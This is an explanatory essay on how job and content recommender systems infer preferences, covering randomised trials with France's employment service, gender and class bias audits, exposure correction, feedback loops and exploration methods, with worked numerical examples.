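The model assumes that people know their chances. A village woman who wrongly believed her chance was 5% would leave the same record as one whose chance really was 5%, but she would apply if she knew her real chance.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call the general difficulty the inversion problem. A designer trains a system to predict behaviour, such as clicks, but hopes to learn what people want, so must infer the state of mind behind the behaviour. People click out of habit or without thinking, so a system that predicts their clicks perfectly may still be wrong about what they want. Bied and colleagues show that the problem remains even when everybody chooses carefully, because an application shows only that applying seemed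 worthwhile, not how much the person stood to gain.

They derive a score for how much a person gains, on average, from seeing an advert. Up to a constant, it is

$$\Gamma = p \times \big[-\ln(1 - p_a)\big]$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that she applies after seeing it. Suppose she would apply for either of two jobs 1% of the time, but would get one of them 2% of the time and the other 6%. The second advert is worth three times as much to her, yet a system that ranks by predicted applications would treat them as equal.

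Ranking by the chance that an advert leads to a hire, $p \times p_a$, is better but still not right. If she would apply for one job 90% of the time and 10% of those applications would succeed, an advert leads to a hire 9% of the time. For another job, with a 20% chance of applying and a 50% chance of success, the figure is 10%. This ranking puts the second job slightly ahead, but the score is 0.23 for the first and 0.11 for the second, because she is much keener on the first job and getting it would be worth more to her.

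### Two experiments in France

Bied and colleagues tested these ideas with France's public employment service, starting with two ways of ranking vacancies. The first, based on the service's own system, compares each vacancy with criteria that job seekers state when they register. Occupation and skills each have a weight of 0.332, distance 0.1, and the lowest acceptable wage 0.066, with small weights for other criteria such as working hours and a driving licence.

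With these weights, recommendations depend heavily on a person's past. If the village woman registered as a seamstress, a clerical job that met every other criterion would score at most about 0.33. A sewing job that was too far away, paid less than her minimum and had the wrong hours could still score 0.80.

The second ranking comes from a neural network trained on past hires to score the job a person got above other jobs. The two rankings have little in common. Among about 18,900 transport and logistics vacancies, the network's top job for a person ranked 2,027th on average by stated criteria, and the top job by stated criteria was ranked 4,403rd by the network.

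In the first experiment, in March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies from one of five lists, assigned at random. Two lists used the original rankings, one from the hiring model and the other based on stated criteria. The other three blended them by keeping the top quarter, half or three-quarters of a shortlist according to the hiring model, then ranking the vacancies kept by stated criteria. People gave the vacancies chosen by stated criteria alone an average of 4.2 out of 10. The hiring model's vacancies scored 0.15 higher, and those from the half-and-half blend scored 0.24 higher. That blend also raised the share of adverts people clicked by 0.64 percentage points, from about 4.2%. Applications differed little, and the experiment led to only three hires.

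In June 2023 the researchers invited 150,000 people and enrolled 30,973. This time they compared six lists, including one that ranked jobs by predicted applications and one that added stated criteria and predicted applications to the hiring model. The last column of the table gives the average $\Gamma$ for each list as a share of the estimated maximum for any ranking.

| How the list ranked vacancies | Average rating out of 10 | Share of adverts that led to an application | Estimated benefit, as a share of the best possible |
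|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 4.9 | 0.31% | 24% |
| Past hires (neural network) | 5.2 | 0.40% | 63% |
| Past hires (decision trees) | 5.3 | 0.53% | 61% |
| Blend of the enriched hiring model and stated criteria | 5.5 | 0.53% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 5.7 | 0.69% | 83% |
| Hiring model enriched with stated criteria and predicted applications | 5.6 | 0.60% | 91% |

(The paper gives two different baseline application rates for the stated-criteria list, 0.15% and 0.31%. The table uses the second, which fits the total of 1,752 applications for 309,730 recommended vacancies.)

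The list that copied people's application behaviour reached 83% of the best possible benefit, and the enriched hiring model reached 91%. Bied and colleagues therefore call the gap between behaviour and welfare "positive but quantitatively modest" in their setting. The gap is small because people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. When the probability of applying, $p_a$, is that small, $-\ln(1 - p_a)$ nearly equals $p_a$, so the benefit of an advert nearly equals the chance that it leads to a hire. They warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations have a stronger effect on whether people apply.

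Stated criteria did worst, at 24%. The list based on them recommended jobs that people had little chance of getting. An application had an estimated 0.4% chance of success, against 1.9% for the enriched hiring model. The criteria came from a registration form with fixed weights, so the result doesn't show that asking people what they want in a better way would fail.

The benefit figures depend on the model used to estimate everyone's chances of success. By the paper's reported rates, the second experiment led to only about 30 hires, which is very little data for those estimates. The enriched hiring model's own score was the only significant predictor of who got hired, so the estimates may favour that model's list. Everyone in the experiments saw recommendations, so the results compare lists with one another and not with ordinary job search.

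The experiments support the idea that people weigh their chances. Because the researchers assigned the lists at random, they could separate the effect of the chance of success on applications from the effect of the match with stated criteria. The estimated cost $c$ is about 0.02 on the scale of the match score, which runs from 0 to 1. With that cost, a fall in the chance of success from 6% to 2% raises the threshold for applying by about 0.67. A designer who treats applications as pure taste would therefore badly misjudge the preferences of anyone whose chances are that much lower.

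Ranking by expected benefit multiplies a job's value by $p$, the chance of getting it. If the office never hires women from the village, $p$ is zero, and the ranking leaves out the clerical job however much the woman wants it. This is reasonable advice for somebody who needs work this week. But the model estimates $p$ from past hires, and the French network's inputs include the job seeker's sex and whether she has children, so it can learn employers' prejudices along with their legitimate requirements. Bied and colleagues list fairness among the problems for later work. A platform that keeps a job's value separate from the chance of getting it can at least tell somebody else, such as a labour inspector, when a job would benefit someone greatly but she has almost no chance of getting it.

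### Audits of job boards and adverts

An auditor can test a recommender by creating two profiles that differ only in gender and comparing the jobs it shows them. Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn did this on Chinese job boards. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that they found gender bias in the boards' recommendations and showed that algorithms that match people to jobs by content produce systematic gaps when gender is one of the inputs. The paired profiles have the same qualifications and history, so different preferences cannot explain the different recommendations. The audit does not show how many real applicants took worse jobs as a result.

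Paid adverts can reach some groups more than others even when the advertiser targets them equally. Muhammad Ali and colleagues (2019) bought job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting settings and found that the audiences differed sharply by gender and race depending on the job, partly because Facebook predicted who would respond to each advert. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) found that an advert for careers in science and technology reached more men than women although its wording was neutral. They traced the gap to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so an algorithm that minimises cost shows the advert to more men. A model trained on the clicks would have fewer clicks from women to learn from, even though women's preferences did not cause the gap.

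Regulators have begun to act on such evidence. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, which also handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither body can compel a company to change its algorithm.

Employers' software also affects recommendations, because it changes an applicant's chance of being hired. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six open language models 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job portal and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. One model chose the woman 1.4% of the time, another 87.3%, and the most balanced 41%. Most models favoured women for work that employers already associate with women, and men for jobs such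 as construction. One model, studied in more detail, tended to pick women when an advert offered flexibility and men when it mentioned travel or night shifts.

In the job-search model, an employer who used the first of these AI models would cut women's $p$ almost to zero. Women who noticed would stop applying, and a recommender trained on applications would treat this as a loss of interest. The study tested models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and forced a choice between two candidates described only by gender, so its results are a poor guide to how often real employers reject women because of such software.

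Some people now ask a chatbot for career advice directly. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found that changing the description of the user had little effect on how well language models answered exam questions, but markedly changed the salary they told that user to request. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of answers would have missed the difference in salary advice. The audits of negotiation advice in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* had similar results. This evidence doesn't show whether users followed the advice or lost pay as a result.

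### When users prefer the stereotyped advice

Users may like recommendations less when a designer removes gender from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, tested this with a system that suggests college subjects. They trained it on data from 16,619 Facebook users to predict each user's declared subject from the pages they had liked. In one version, men received suggestions based on other men's subjects, and women received suggestions based on other women's. For the "debiased" version, they represented each user as a list of numbers, calculated the average difference between men and women, and removed that component from every user's list.

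They then recruited 202 students at an American university and randomly assigned them to one of the two versions, except that the few who were non-binary or did not give their gender all got the debiased version. Each student received three suggestions. The gender-based version suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased one suggested computer science to men and women about equally often. The researchers asked whether the student would consider each subject as a possible career, and gave 1 point for yes, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for no. The average score was 0.372 for the gender-based version and 0.279 for the debiased one.

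Students were least willing to consider subjects they thought the other gender dominated. These subjects scored 0.23, compared with 0.34 when students saw no imbalance and 0.36 when they thought their own gender dominated. The gap was small among students who said they would not mind a career dominated by the other gender. Wang and colleagues suggest that unconscious bias may explain the pattern, but they acknowledge that an unbiased student may expect discrimination in such a career. The two explanations call for different responses. In the job-search model, a woman who expects employers to treat her worse in engineering faces a higher threshold, and her refusal reflects a judgement about employers.

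The study's weaknesses affect both halves of its conclusion. Only 18% of the students were still open to suggestions about their subject, and this openness predicted their answers better than anything else the researchers tested. The researchers also removed a term that favours popular subjects, but only in the debiased version, so some students may have rejected its suggestions because they were obscure and not because they crossed gender lines.

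Wang and colleagues report that removing gender did not reduce accuracy, but both versions of their recommender were only slightly better than guessing. On their measure for the top 20 suggestions, the debiased version scored 0.013 and the original 0.007, while picking 20 of the 1,380 subjects at random would score about 0.005. The measure of unfairness also fell by just 2%. The study is good evidence that people may turn down advice that crosses gender lines, but it can't show how much accuracy a recommender that worked well would lose if gender were removed.

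### Class is harder to audit

Class affects which jobs people can take at least as directly as gender does, but fewer audits examine it, partly because it is harder to isolate. A profile usually has a single field for gender, which an auditor can change while leaving everything else alone. Class shows up in someone's address, school, gaps between jobs, and whether they have a car, and changing all of these also changes which jobs they could do. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi avoided using names to indicate gender partly because names can also suggest social background, which would have mixed class into the comparison.

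De Ruijt and Bhulai warn that commuting time can reflect wealth, for instance when an office is in central London and only well-paid people can live nearby. A recommender that favours short commutes will then favour better-off applicants, even without any information about income. A long commute is also a burden, so a poor applicant may want the recommender to take distance into account. A bus or a housing allowance would change how much the distance matters, but the recommender has no information about whether either will be provided.

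The registration form has a similar problem. Someone who has been out of work for a long time without benefits may enter a very low minimum wage, because almost any job is better than none. The form records this as a preference, and a recommender that treats it as one has no basis for ranking better-paid jobs higher, since nearly every vacancy pays more than their minimum. Recruiters on Jobindex, the Danish job portal studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), can filter CVs by salary expectation, so a low figure may also affect which employers find them.

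The French experiments could have tested some of this. About half of the job seekers in the first one received no unemployment benefit, and the model predicts that they would apply for worse jobs than the others. The researchers report the effects for each list as averages over both groups. To test the prediction, they would need to compare the two groups' thresholds, allowing for other differences such as work history.

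An auditor could test a platform for class bias by creating pairs of profiles with the same skills and experience, but giving one an address in a poorer area, a lower minimum acceptable wage and a shorter maximum commute. The auditor could then compare the pay of the jobs recommended to each profile, and repeat the test changing one field at a time. If lowering the minimum acceptable wage alone leads to worse jobs, the platform is treating a person's need for work as a preference for those jobs, and the designer can fix that without guessing what anyone wants. If the shorter commute causes the gap, the auditor still has to find out whether real users who enter a short commute prefer it or have no way to travel further.

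### What each design costs

Removing gender from the data is not enough to make recommendations fair, because career gaps, the wording of a CV and past jobs all carry information about gender. De Ruijt and Bhulai found that authors who discuss fairness too often think this remedy, the simplest one, is sufficient. If the platform deletes the field, it also can't check whether men and women get different recommendations. It is better to keep gender out of the ranking but let auditors use it. Even then, the village woman's recommendations would hardly change, because her record contains only sewing.

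Equalising exposure means showing each job to men and women in the same proportions, or showing both the same number of adverts of a certain kind. When LinkedIn's engineers moved less popular but still relevant vacancies up the list, applications for those vacancies rose, which suggests that people will respond to some of the change. The engineers did this to spread applicants more evenly, not to correct for gender, so the result doesn't show how many women would apply for jobs that mostly men had applied for. Irrelevant adverts would also waste people's time, and De Ruijt and Bhulai mention work suggesting that poor recommendations can make users lose trust in a site.

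When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each language model to choose women for half of all interviews, most models still chose them for lower-paid jobs, with pay gaps of about 9% to 57%. One model chose them for better-paid jobs. A platform that shows each group the same number of jobs should therefore also compare the pay and security of those jobs.

Ranking by expected benefit did best in France, and it is the only one of these designs with a large randomised test of how job seekers responded. It roughly doubled applications compared with the list based on stated criteria. But it is useful because it accurately predicts whom employers will hire, and those predictions also pass on employers' prejudices. It can also send many people to the same vacancy, because Bied and colleagues rank vacancies separately for each person.

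A platform could instead show two lists side by side, one of jobs the person is likely to get and one of jobs that match what she wants. The first list would offer sewing and the second the clerical job, with a note that the office seldom hires women from the village. She would see separately what a single score combines. The platform would also get better data, because a click on the second list is evidence that a job interests her even though she knows she may not get it.

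Nobody in the French experiments saw two lists, but for the first two vacancies, some people saw star ratings for how well the job matched their criteria and how likely they were to be hired. Among people whose list followed their stated criteria, those who saw the stars rated the vacancies 0.28 points lower than those who did not, but the stars made no clear difference to clicks or applications. Perhaps people liked the jobs less once they saw how small their chances were. If so, a platform that adds the second list should be careful about using ratings to judge it, because accurate information about a barrier could make a desirable job look unpopular.

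The closest evidence on letting people go beyond a single list comes from recruiters. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that an algorithm's lists of candidates were less balanced by gender than the lists recruiters made by searching. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's suggestions and then searched. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, often based on how hard it seemed to fill, so some of the difference may come from the vacancies. Job seekers may also search differently from recruiters. A village woman who has only ever sewn might search for "sewing" unless the platform has already shown her that the office exists.

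## Checking whether a system narrows the options it learns from

A job platform that shows village women only sewing orders limits their choices, as do the office's hiring rule and the long walk to town. The rule and the walk lie outside the system, so a designer has to estimate their effects from choices or from other people's records. Exposure, meaning whether and how often a system has shown someone an option, is easier to study because the system produces it and can log it.

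Suppose a user likes two kinds of item equally and clicks on half the items of each kind that a platform shows her. The platform shows her 90 items of the first kind and 10 of the second, perhaps only because it had more of the first kind when it launched. She clicks on 45 of the first and 5 of the second. The next 100 items she sees depend on how the platform uses those clicks.

| How the platform allocates the next 100 items | First kind | Second kind |
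|---|---|---|
| In proportion to clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Everything to the kind with more clicks | 100 | 0 |
| In proportion to clicks per item shown | 50 | 50 |

Without random variation in clicks, the first rule produces the same 90 to 10 split every time, so an accident at launch lasts forever. Real clicks vary by chance, so if the platform uses only the latest batch, the split drifts until one kind disappears, and about nine times in ten that will be the second kind. Under the second rule, the second kind disappears at once, and the platform never gets another click that could correct the mistake. Only the third rule reveals the tie, because 45 out of 90 is the same rate as 5 out of 10.

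Allocating space by clicks can also exaggerate a real preference. If the user clicks on 40% of the items she sees of the first kind and 60% of the second, the second kind takes up more space than the first after six updates. After twelve, the platform gives the first kind only about 6% of the space, although she would still click on 40% of those items.

### Correcting for what people saw

Dividing clicks by exposure requires a record of what each person saw. If there is none, a designer can treat exposure as a hidden variable and estimate it, as Liang, Charlin and colleagues (2015) did in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*. Their model starts with a probability $\mu$ that the user saw the item. If she clicked, she must have seen it. If she didn't, the model updates the probability. In a simplified version, where $c$ is the chance that she would click on the item if she saw it, the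 update is

$$P(\text{saw it} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\mu(1-c)}{\mu(1-c) + (1-\mu)}$$

Suppose $\mu$, the prior chance that she saw the item, is 50%. If the model expects her to click 90% of the time when she sees it, a missing click means there is only a 9% chance that she saw it, so it hardly counts as a refusal. If the model expects her to click 10% of the time, that chance is 47%. The model can also use other information about exposure, such as location. A New Yorker who has never been to a restaurant in Las Vegas has probably not rejected it.

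Liang and colleagues found that this method matched or beat a leading alternative on four kinds of data, including music listening and visits to venues. But the results were very sensitive to the choice of $\mu$. The method also uses its own predictions to decide which missing clicks matter. If the platform has never shown village women a clerical advert, none of them will have clicked on one, so the model will predict little interest and treat the missing clicks as fairly good evidence of refusal.

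A designer who knows how likely the system was to show each item can use inverse propensity weighting. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing a film to a user with giving a drug to a patient. In both cases, researchers see the result only for those who received the treatment, so they give more weight to results that were unlikely to be observed:

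$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

$U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, and $P_{u,i}$ is the probability of observing user $u$'s response to item $i$. $\delta_{u,i}$ is the quantity to be averaged, which might be a click, a rating or a prediction error. In the 90 to 10 example, the 45 clicks become 45/0.9 = 50, and the 5 clicks become 5/0.1 = 50.

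The correction makes the estimate right on average, but less precise. Each click on the second kind now counts ten times, so two extra clicks by chance would raise its total from 50 to 70. The standard error of the total is about 16 for the second kind and 5 for the first.

To test the method, Schnabel and colleagues used a computer to fill in the missing entries in a set of film ratings, so that they knew every rating, then revealed 5% of them, mostly high ones. They compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to many films that users would rate one star. The second wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films that users would rate four stars, a much smaller mistake. The ordinary average error over the revealed ratings was 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second, so the worse predictions looked far better. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026, and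 the weighted estimates matched them.

Weighting also improved predictions of people's ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats. For songs, it cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. However, the researchers estimated the probabilities for the songs using a small sample of ratings of random songs, which an ordinary platform would have only if it deliberately collected one.

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes estimating these probabilities for exposure as an open problem. A platform can avoid it by recording the probabilities as it makes each recommendation. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) assumes such records and also weights what people did when the system did not recommend an item. This shows how much difference a recommendation makes, which matters if some women would have heard about the clerical job anyway.

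Weighting fails for items the system never shows, because there are no responses to weight and the probability to divide by is zero. This is common. For example, a recommender that always shows the ten highest-scoring adverts gives every other advert a probability of zero.

Averaging over groups can hide the problem. Suppose the platform shows the clerical advert to half the women in town and to none in the village, and the two places have equal numbers of women. The overall probability of seeing the advert is then 25%. Dividing clicks per woman by 25% gives the click rate of the women in town, though it seems to cover the women in both places.

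### When exposure changes taste

These corrections assume that the user's click rate for each kind stays the same however often the platform shows it. But suppose a year of seeing mostly the first kind leads her to click on 60% of it and 30% of the second. Dividing clicks by exposure then correctly shows that she prefers the first kind, but not that the platform caused the preference. To find out, the designer would have to vary exposure at random and check whether people who have seen more of a kind click on it at a higher rate.

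*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a platform that offers a short menu in each round to a user whose tastes depend on her past choices. She picks an item with probability proportional to its score, and the scores depend on the share of her past choices that went to each item. At first, the platform does not know how her past choices affect the scores. It aims to earn as much as possible, for example from advertising, while keeping her choices varied.

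Agarwal and Brown make two main assumptions. The first is that every item on a menu always has some minimum chance of being picked. The second is that the platform can learn how a person would choose after any history by watching her choose after a few similar histories. The second assumption holds if the scores follow fairly simple curves, but not for some neural networks. If the platform had to observe her after very different histories, learning her tastes could take an exponential number of rounds.

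Under these assumptions, their algorithm keeps her choices varied while its regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best varied mix of items that the platform could get her to choose regardless of her history. The average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly towards zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls to a tenth after 10,000 rounds, or about 27 years for someone who sees one menu a day.

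No algorithm can do as well against some more ambitious targets, even if it knows a user's tastes perfectly, because getting the best later results may require an early commitment that cannot be undone. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for variety, which keeps users out of habits that are hard to break.

A designer could use this result to guarantee variety at a limited loss to the platform, but the result does not guarantee that the user is better off. The first assumption also fails for a job the village woman cannot get, because she has no chance of taking it however often it appears on the menu. Her memory in this model never fades, so after 1,000 sewing jobs she would have to take 1,000 clerical jobs before the two had equal shares of her history.

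Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people come to like what they already lean towards and to dislike more what they already dislike. They represent a person's taste $p$ and an item $q$ as arrows of length 1. Her liking for the item is $p^\top q$, which runs from −1 to 1. After she sees the item, her taste becomes

$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

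which is then rescaled to length 1. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how easily she is swayed.

If the platform keeps showing one item that she likes even slightly, her taste moves all the way to it. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and her liking for sewing starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A platform that showed her only sewing would get excellent feedback, even if she had liked the clerical job more at the start.

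Dean and Morgenstern therefore study a different goal, leaving her taste as it was. Always showing the item closest to her taste makes her taste drift towards that item, unless the two already match exactly. A random mix of items can keep her taste roughly in place. For example, if her taste lies halfway between two items, each 30 degrees away, showing each half the time keeps it close to its starting point because the pulls balance. If each item were more than 45 degrees away, the balance would be unstable and her taste would drift away.

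The guarantee holds with high probability if the set of items is varied enough, the person becomes harder to sway over time, and the platform knows her initial taste, which it can sometimes infer from her reactions. But if her taste had already adapted to having few options, the guarantee would preserve that adaptation. A designer who wanted to help her would have to allow her taste to change, and would need some other reason to think the change was good for her.

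Both papers prove their guarantees under an assumed rule for how tastes change. Before relying on either guarantee, a designer would need evidence that real users' tastes change in roughly that way.

### Evidence on feedback loops

Even if tastes are fixed, a feedback loop can narrow what people do. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and a steady supply of new items. They paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in the pair's chosen items with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

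When the researchers trained the recommenders once, users became slightly too alike, but the effect faded. When they retrained repeatedly on the users' latest behaviour, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes justified. The overlap kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations tended to become more like other users, so an average could hide the harm to people with unusual tastes. In a preliminary test, weighting reduced the overlap and made users better off.

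More recent simulations show that the result depends on what one measures. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that as people rely more on recommendations in an online shop, each person buys a wider range of products, but the population as a whole buys a much narrower one. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) held reliance fixed and found that each person's range shrank over time with every recommender and dataset tested. Heavier reliance mainly changed how wide the range was at the start. An auditor who compared heavy and light users on a single day could therefore see a gain in variety and miss the decline over time.

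Evidence from live platforms is more mixed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations increased viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. This is good evidence against the idea that better recommendations always concentrate demand, though all the researchers have posts at Netflix. The effect on the most niche titles was minimal, and an option that matters to only a few users, as the clerical job might, could be similarly niche.

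Studies of political recommendations also disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit of YouTube that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another that found YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream channels. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites experiments on YouTube in which short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Those experiments measured opinions after a short time, so they are weak evidence about whether people's options narrow over years.

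A randomised experiment on a Chinese short-video platform suggests that a little exposure can change a feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report on a 2022 campaign in which celebrity videos urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these videos for a random group of users until each had seen one. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it ended.

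Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. In their view, the campaign supplied the missing feedback, and the system then changed those users' feeds. This is the 90 to 10 problem in reverse, with one extra showing revealing an interest the platform had missed. But the researchers inferred this explanation and did not observe the system learning. In the following weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feeds rose by only 0.6% relative to the control group, compared with 3.9% for games. The ranking system uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later may instead have received more of what it shows at night.

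People who use a platform less may be more prone to filter bubbles than active users. To identify filter bubbles, *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compared the share of all video categories each user had interacted with to the median user's share. Over seven days, the proportion of users in a filter bubble stayed stable among active users and rose among those who watched fewer than three videos a day. However, a week is short, and people who watch little would fall behind the median as others accumulate categories, even if the recommender treated everyone alike.

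### An audit, in order

The evidence is too mixed for an auditor to assume either that a system narrows people's options or that it doesn't. The following steps would test a particular system, with the village platform as the example.

1. **Log what the system showed.** For every advert, record who saw it, when, in what position, and which version of the model chose it. Record also the probability of showing it, and the adverts that were eligible but not shown. Chaney and colleagues recommend logging details of the recommender alongside people's behaviour, because otherwise nobody can later separate the two.

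2. **Measure each group's range of exposure.** Count the kinds of job shown to each woman, and not just those she clicked on. A useful measure is the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of kinds. A 50 to 50 split between two kinds scores 2, and a 90 to 10 split scores about 1.4. Calculate it for each person as well as for the group. If 90 women see only sewing and 10 see only clerical work, the group scores 1.4 but every woman in it scores 1.

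3. **Compare estimates with and without the correction.** Rank the kinds of job by clicks, then by clicks weighted for exposure, separately for the village and the town. If the order changes, exposure was driving the original ranking. If the village has never seen a kind of job, report its score as missing. A low corrected score may still reflect the office's hiring rule.

4. **Keep a randomised slice.** Choose a small share of adverts at random from all those that are eligible, which is the simplest form of exploration. If 1,000 women each see 100 adverts a month, a 1% slice gives 1,000 random showings. With ten kinds of job, that is 100 showings per kind. This would pin down a click rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, but a kind with a click rate of 1% would get about one click, so the auditor would need to pool several months. Use the slice to test new models too, because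 ordinary logs favour models that resemble the one that produced them.

5. **Repeat after retraining.** Chaney and colleagues found lasting harm only with repeated training, so a system can pass the first audit and fail the fifth. Keep some randomly chosen users on the old model for comparison, and follow the same people for months. Check the random slice for changes in taste as well. If village women click less and less on random clerical adverts while their ordinary feeds fill with sewing, their tastes may be following the feed, or they may have heard about the office's rule, so the auditor should ask them.

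## Widening options in order to learn preferences

When village women click less and less on clerical adverts, an auditor can ask them why. But a woman who has never had the chance to take a clerical job may not know whether she would choose it, and her record does not show this either. While the office hires nobody from the village, the log is equally consistent with the job being worth 3 to the women and with it being worth −2. Weighting for exposure cannot help, because there are no responses to weight.

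A designer can fill the gap by assuming, for example, that village women have the same tastes as women in town. This may be right, but testing it means giving some village women the option and seeing whether they take it.

### How many offers to make

Suppose the invented office agrees to hire from the village, and the platform offers the job to randomly chosen women. The designer wants to know whether about 20% of them would accept or only about 1%. If each woman decides independently and accepts with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ women all refuse is $(1-p)^n$.

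| Offers, all refused | Chance if 20% would accept | Chance if 1% would accept | Odds in favour of 1%, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 11% | 90% | 8 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 74% | 600 to 1 |

A single refusal is very weak evidence because it is nearly as likely in one case as in the other, but thirty refusals in a row almost rule out the 20% rate.

One acceptance among the thirty would not show that the rate is about 20%, because at least one woman would accept 26% of the time even if the true rate were 1%. A better rule is to conclude that the rate is about 20% only if two or more accept. This rule is wrong about 1% of the time if the true rate is 20%, and about 4% of the time if it is 1%. The platform can make the offers one at a time and stop at the second acceptance, so the office needs only two vacancies. If 20% of the women would accept, the trial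 takes ten offers on average.

Thirty refusals would not show that nobody wants the job, because even if 5% of the women would accept, there would be a 21% chance that all thirty refused. Ruling out a 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence takes 59 refusals with no acceptances. These figures also assume that the women decide independently. If the thirty came from ten families that each decided as one, there would be only ten independent answers, and even if 20% of the families were willing, there would be an 11% chance that all ten refused.

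### Which adverts to show

Real job offers are expensive, so a platform will want some idea of which jobs deserve them. Adverts are a cheaper way to find out. The simplest method is to fill a few slots at random, but this spends as many showings on familiar kinds of job as on unfamiliar ones. Bandit rules spend more on the options they are unsure about. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.)

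Suppose the platform has shown village women a sewing advert 100 times for 20 clicks, and a clerical advert 5 times for none. If it started out treating every click rate as equally likely, its estimates are now 21% for sewing and 14% for clerical work. A system that ranks by these estimates will not show the clerical advert again, even though the clerical estimate is far less certain. An upper confidence bound rule ranks each advert by the top of its plausible range. If the top is set two standard deviations above the estimate, it is 29% for sewing and 39% for clerical work, so the rule shows the clerical advert next. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each advert's plausible range and shows the advert with the highest draw. It would pick the clerical advert about a quarter of the time, but only about once in 500 after 30 showings without a click.

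This tapering off saves space if click rates never change. But if the women ignore the advert because they know about the office's rule, the platform will have almost stopped showing it by the time the office drops the rule. A designer who expects limits to lift should keep a small minimum share of the space for every kind of job.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested reserved slots and Thompson sampling on a short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary trial, both groups of users share one catalogue, so a video discovered through exploration in one group soon reaches the other, and the trial misses much of the benefit. The study therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. One group's feed reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. A video lost access to those slots once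 it had received a set number of positive interactions, and the study counted only the interactions it received afterwards. Over three months, 48% more videos in this group than in the comparison group went on to receive over 10,000 positive interactions. The gains were 51% at a threshold of one million and 54% at ten million.

To see whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, the researchers hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model based on surveys, fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would help but warn that the gain may level off.

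For Thompson sampling, they replaced the ranking model's score for each video with a random draw:

$$\text{score} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\phi^\top\hat\beta,\ \sigma^2\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers the neural network uses to describe a user and video, $\hat\beta$ holds the fitted weights, and $\sigma^2$ sets the amount of noise. $\Sigma$ accumulates the descriptions of all the user-video pairs already in the log. The second term, the variance, is large when a pair is unlike those in the log, so unfamiliar pairs get more varied scores and sometimes reach the top. Over six weeks, the number of topics each user responded to positively rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied users also rose.

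Some details of the design limit how far these results apply to a job platform. The reserved slots went to new videos that resembled what each user had already watched, so the equivalent for a village woman would be new sewing adverts. Thompson sampling chose only among candidates that an earlier stage had picked from billions of videos. The system's uncertainty estimates were higher for new and unpopular videos but about the same for active and inactive users, so its exploration did little to favour the people it had the least data on.

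*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a live experiment in which a language model summarised each user's interests and suggested new ones. For every request, the platform sampled one summarised interest and one suggested interest. The suggested interests accounted for most of the gain in novelty. According to the paper, some became lasting interests, though the percentages may look small. A language model's suggestions for a seamstress could easily be based on another stereotype, so a job platform would need to audit them.

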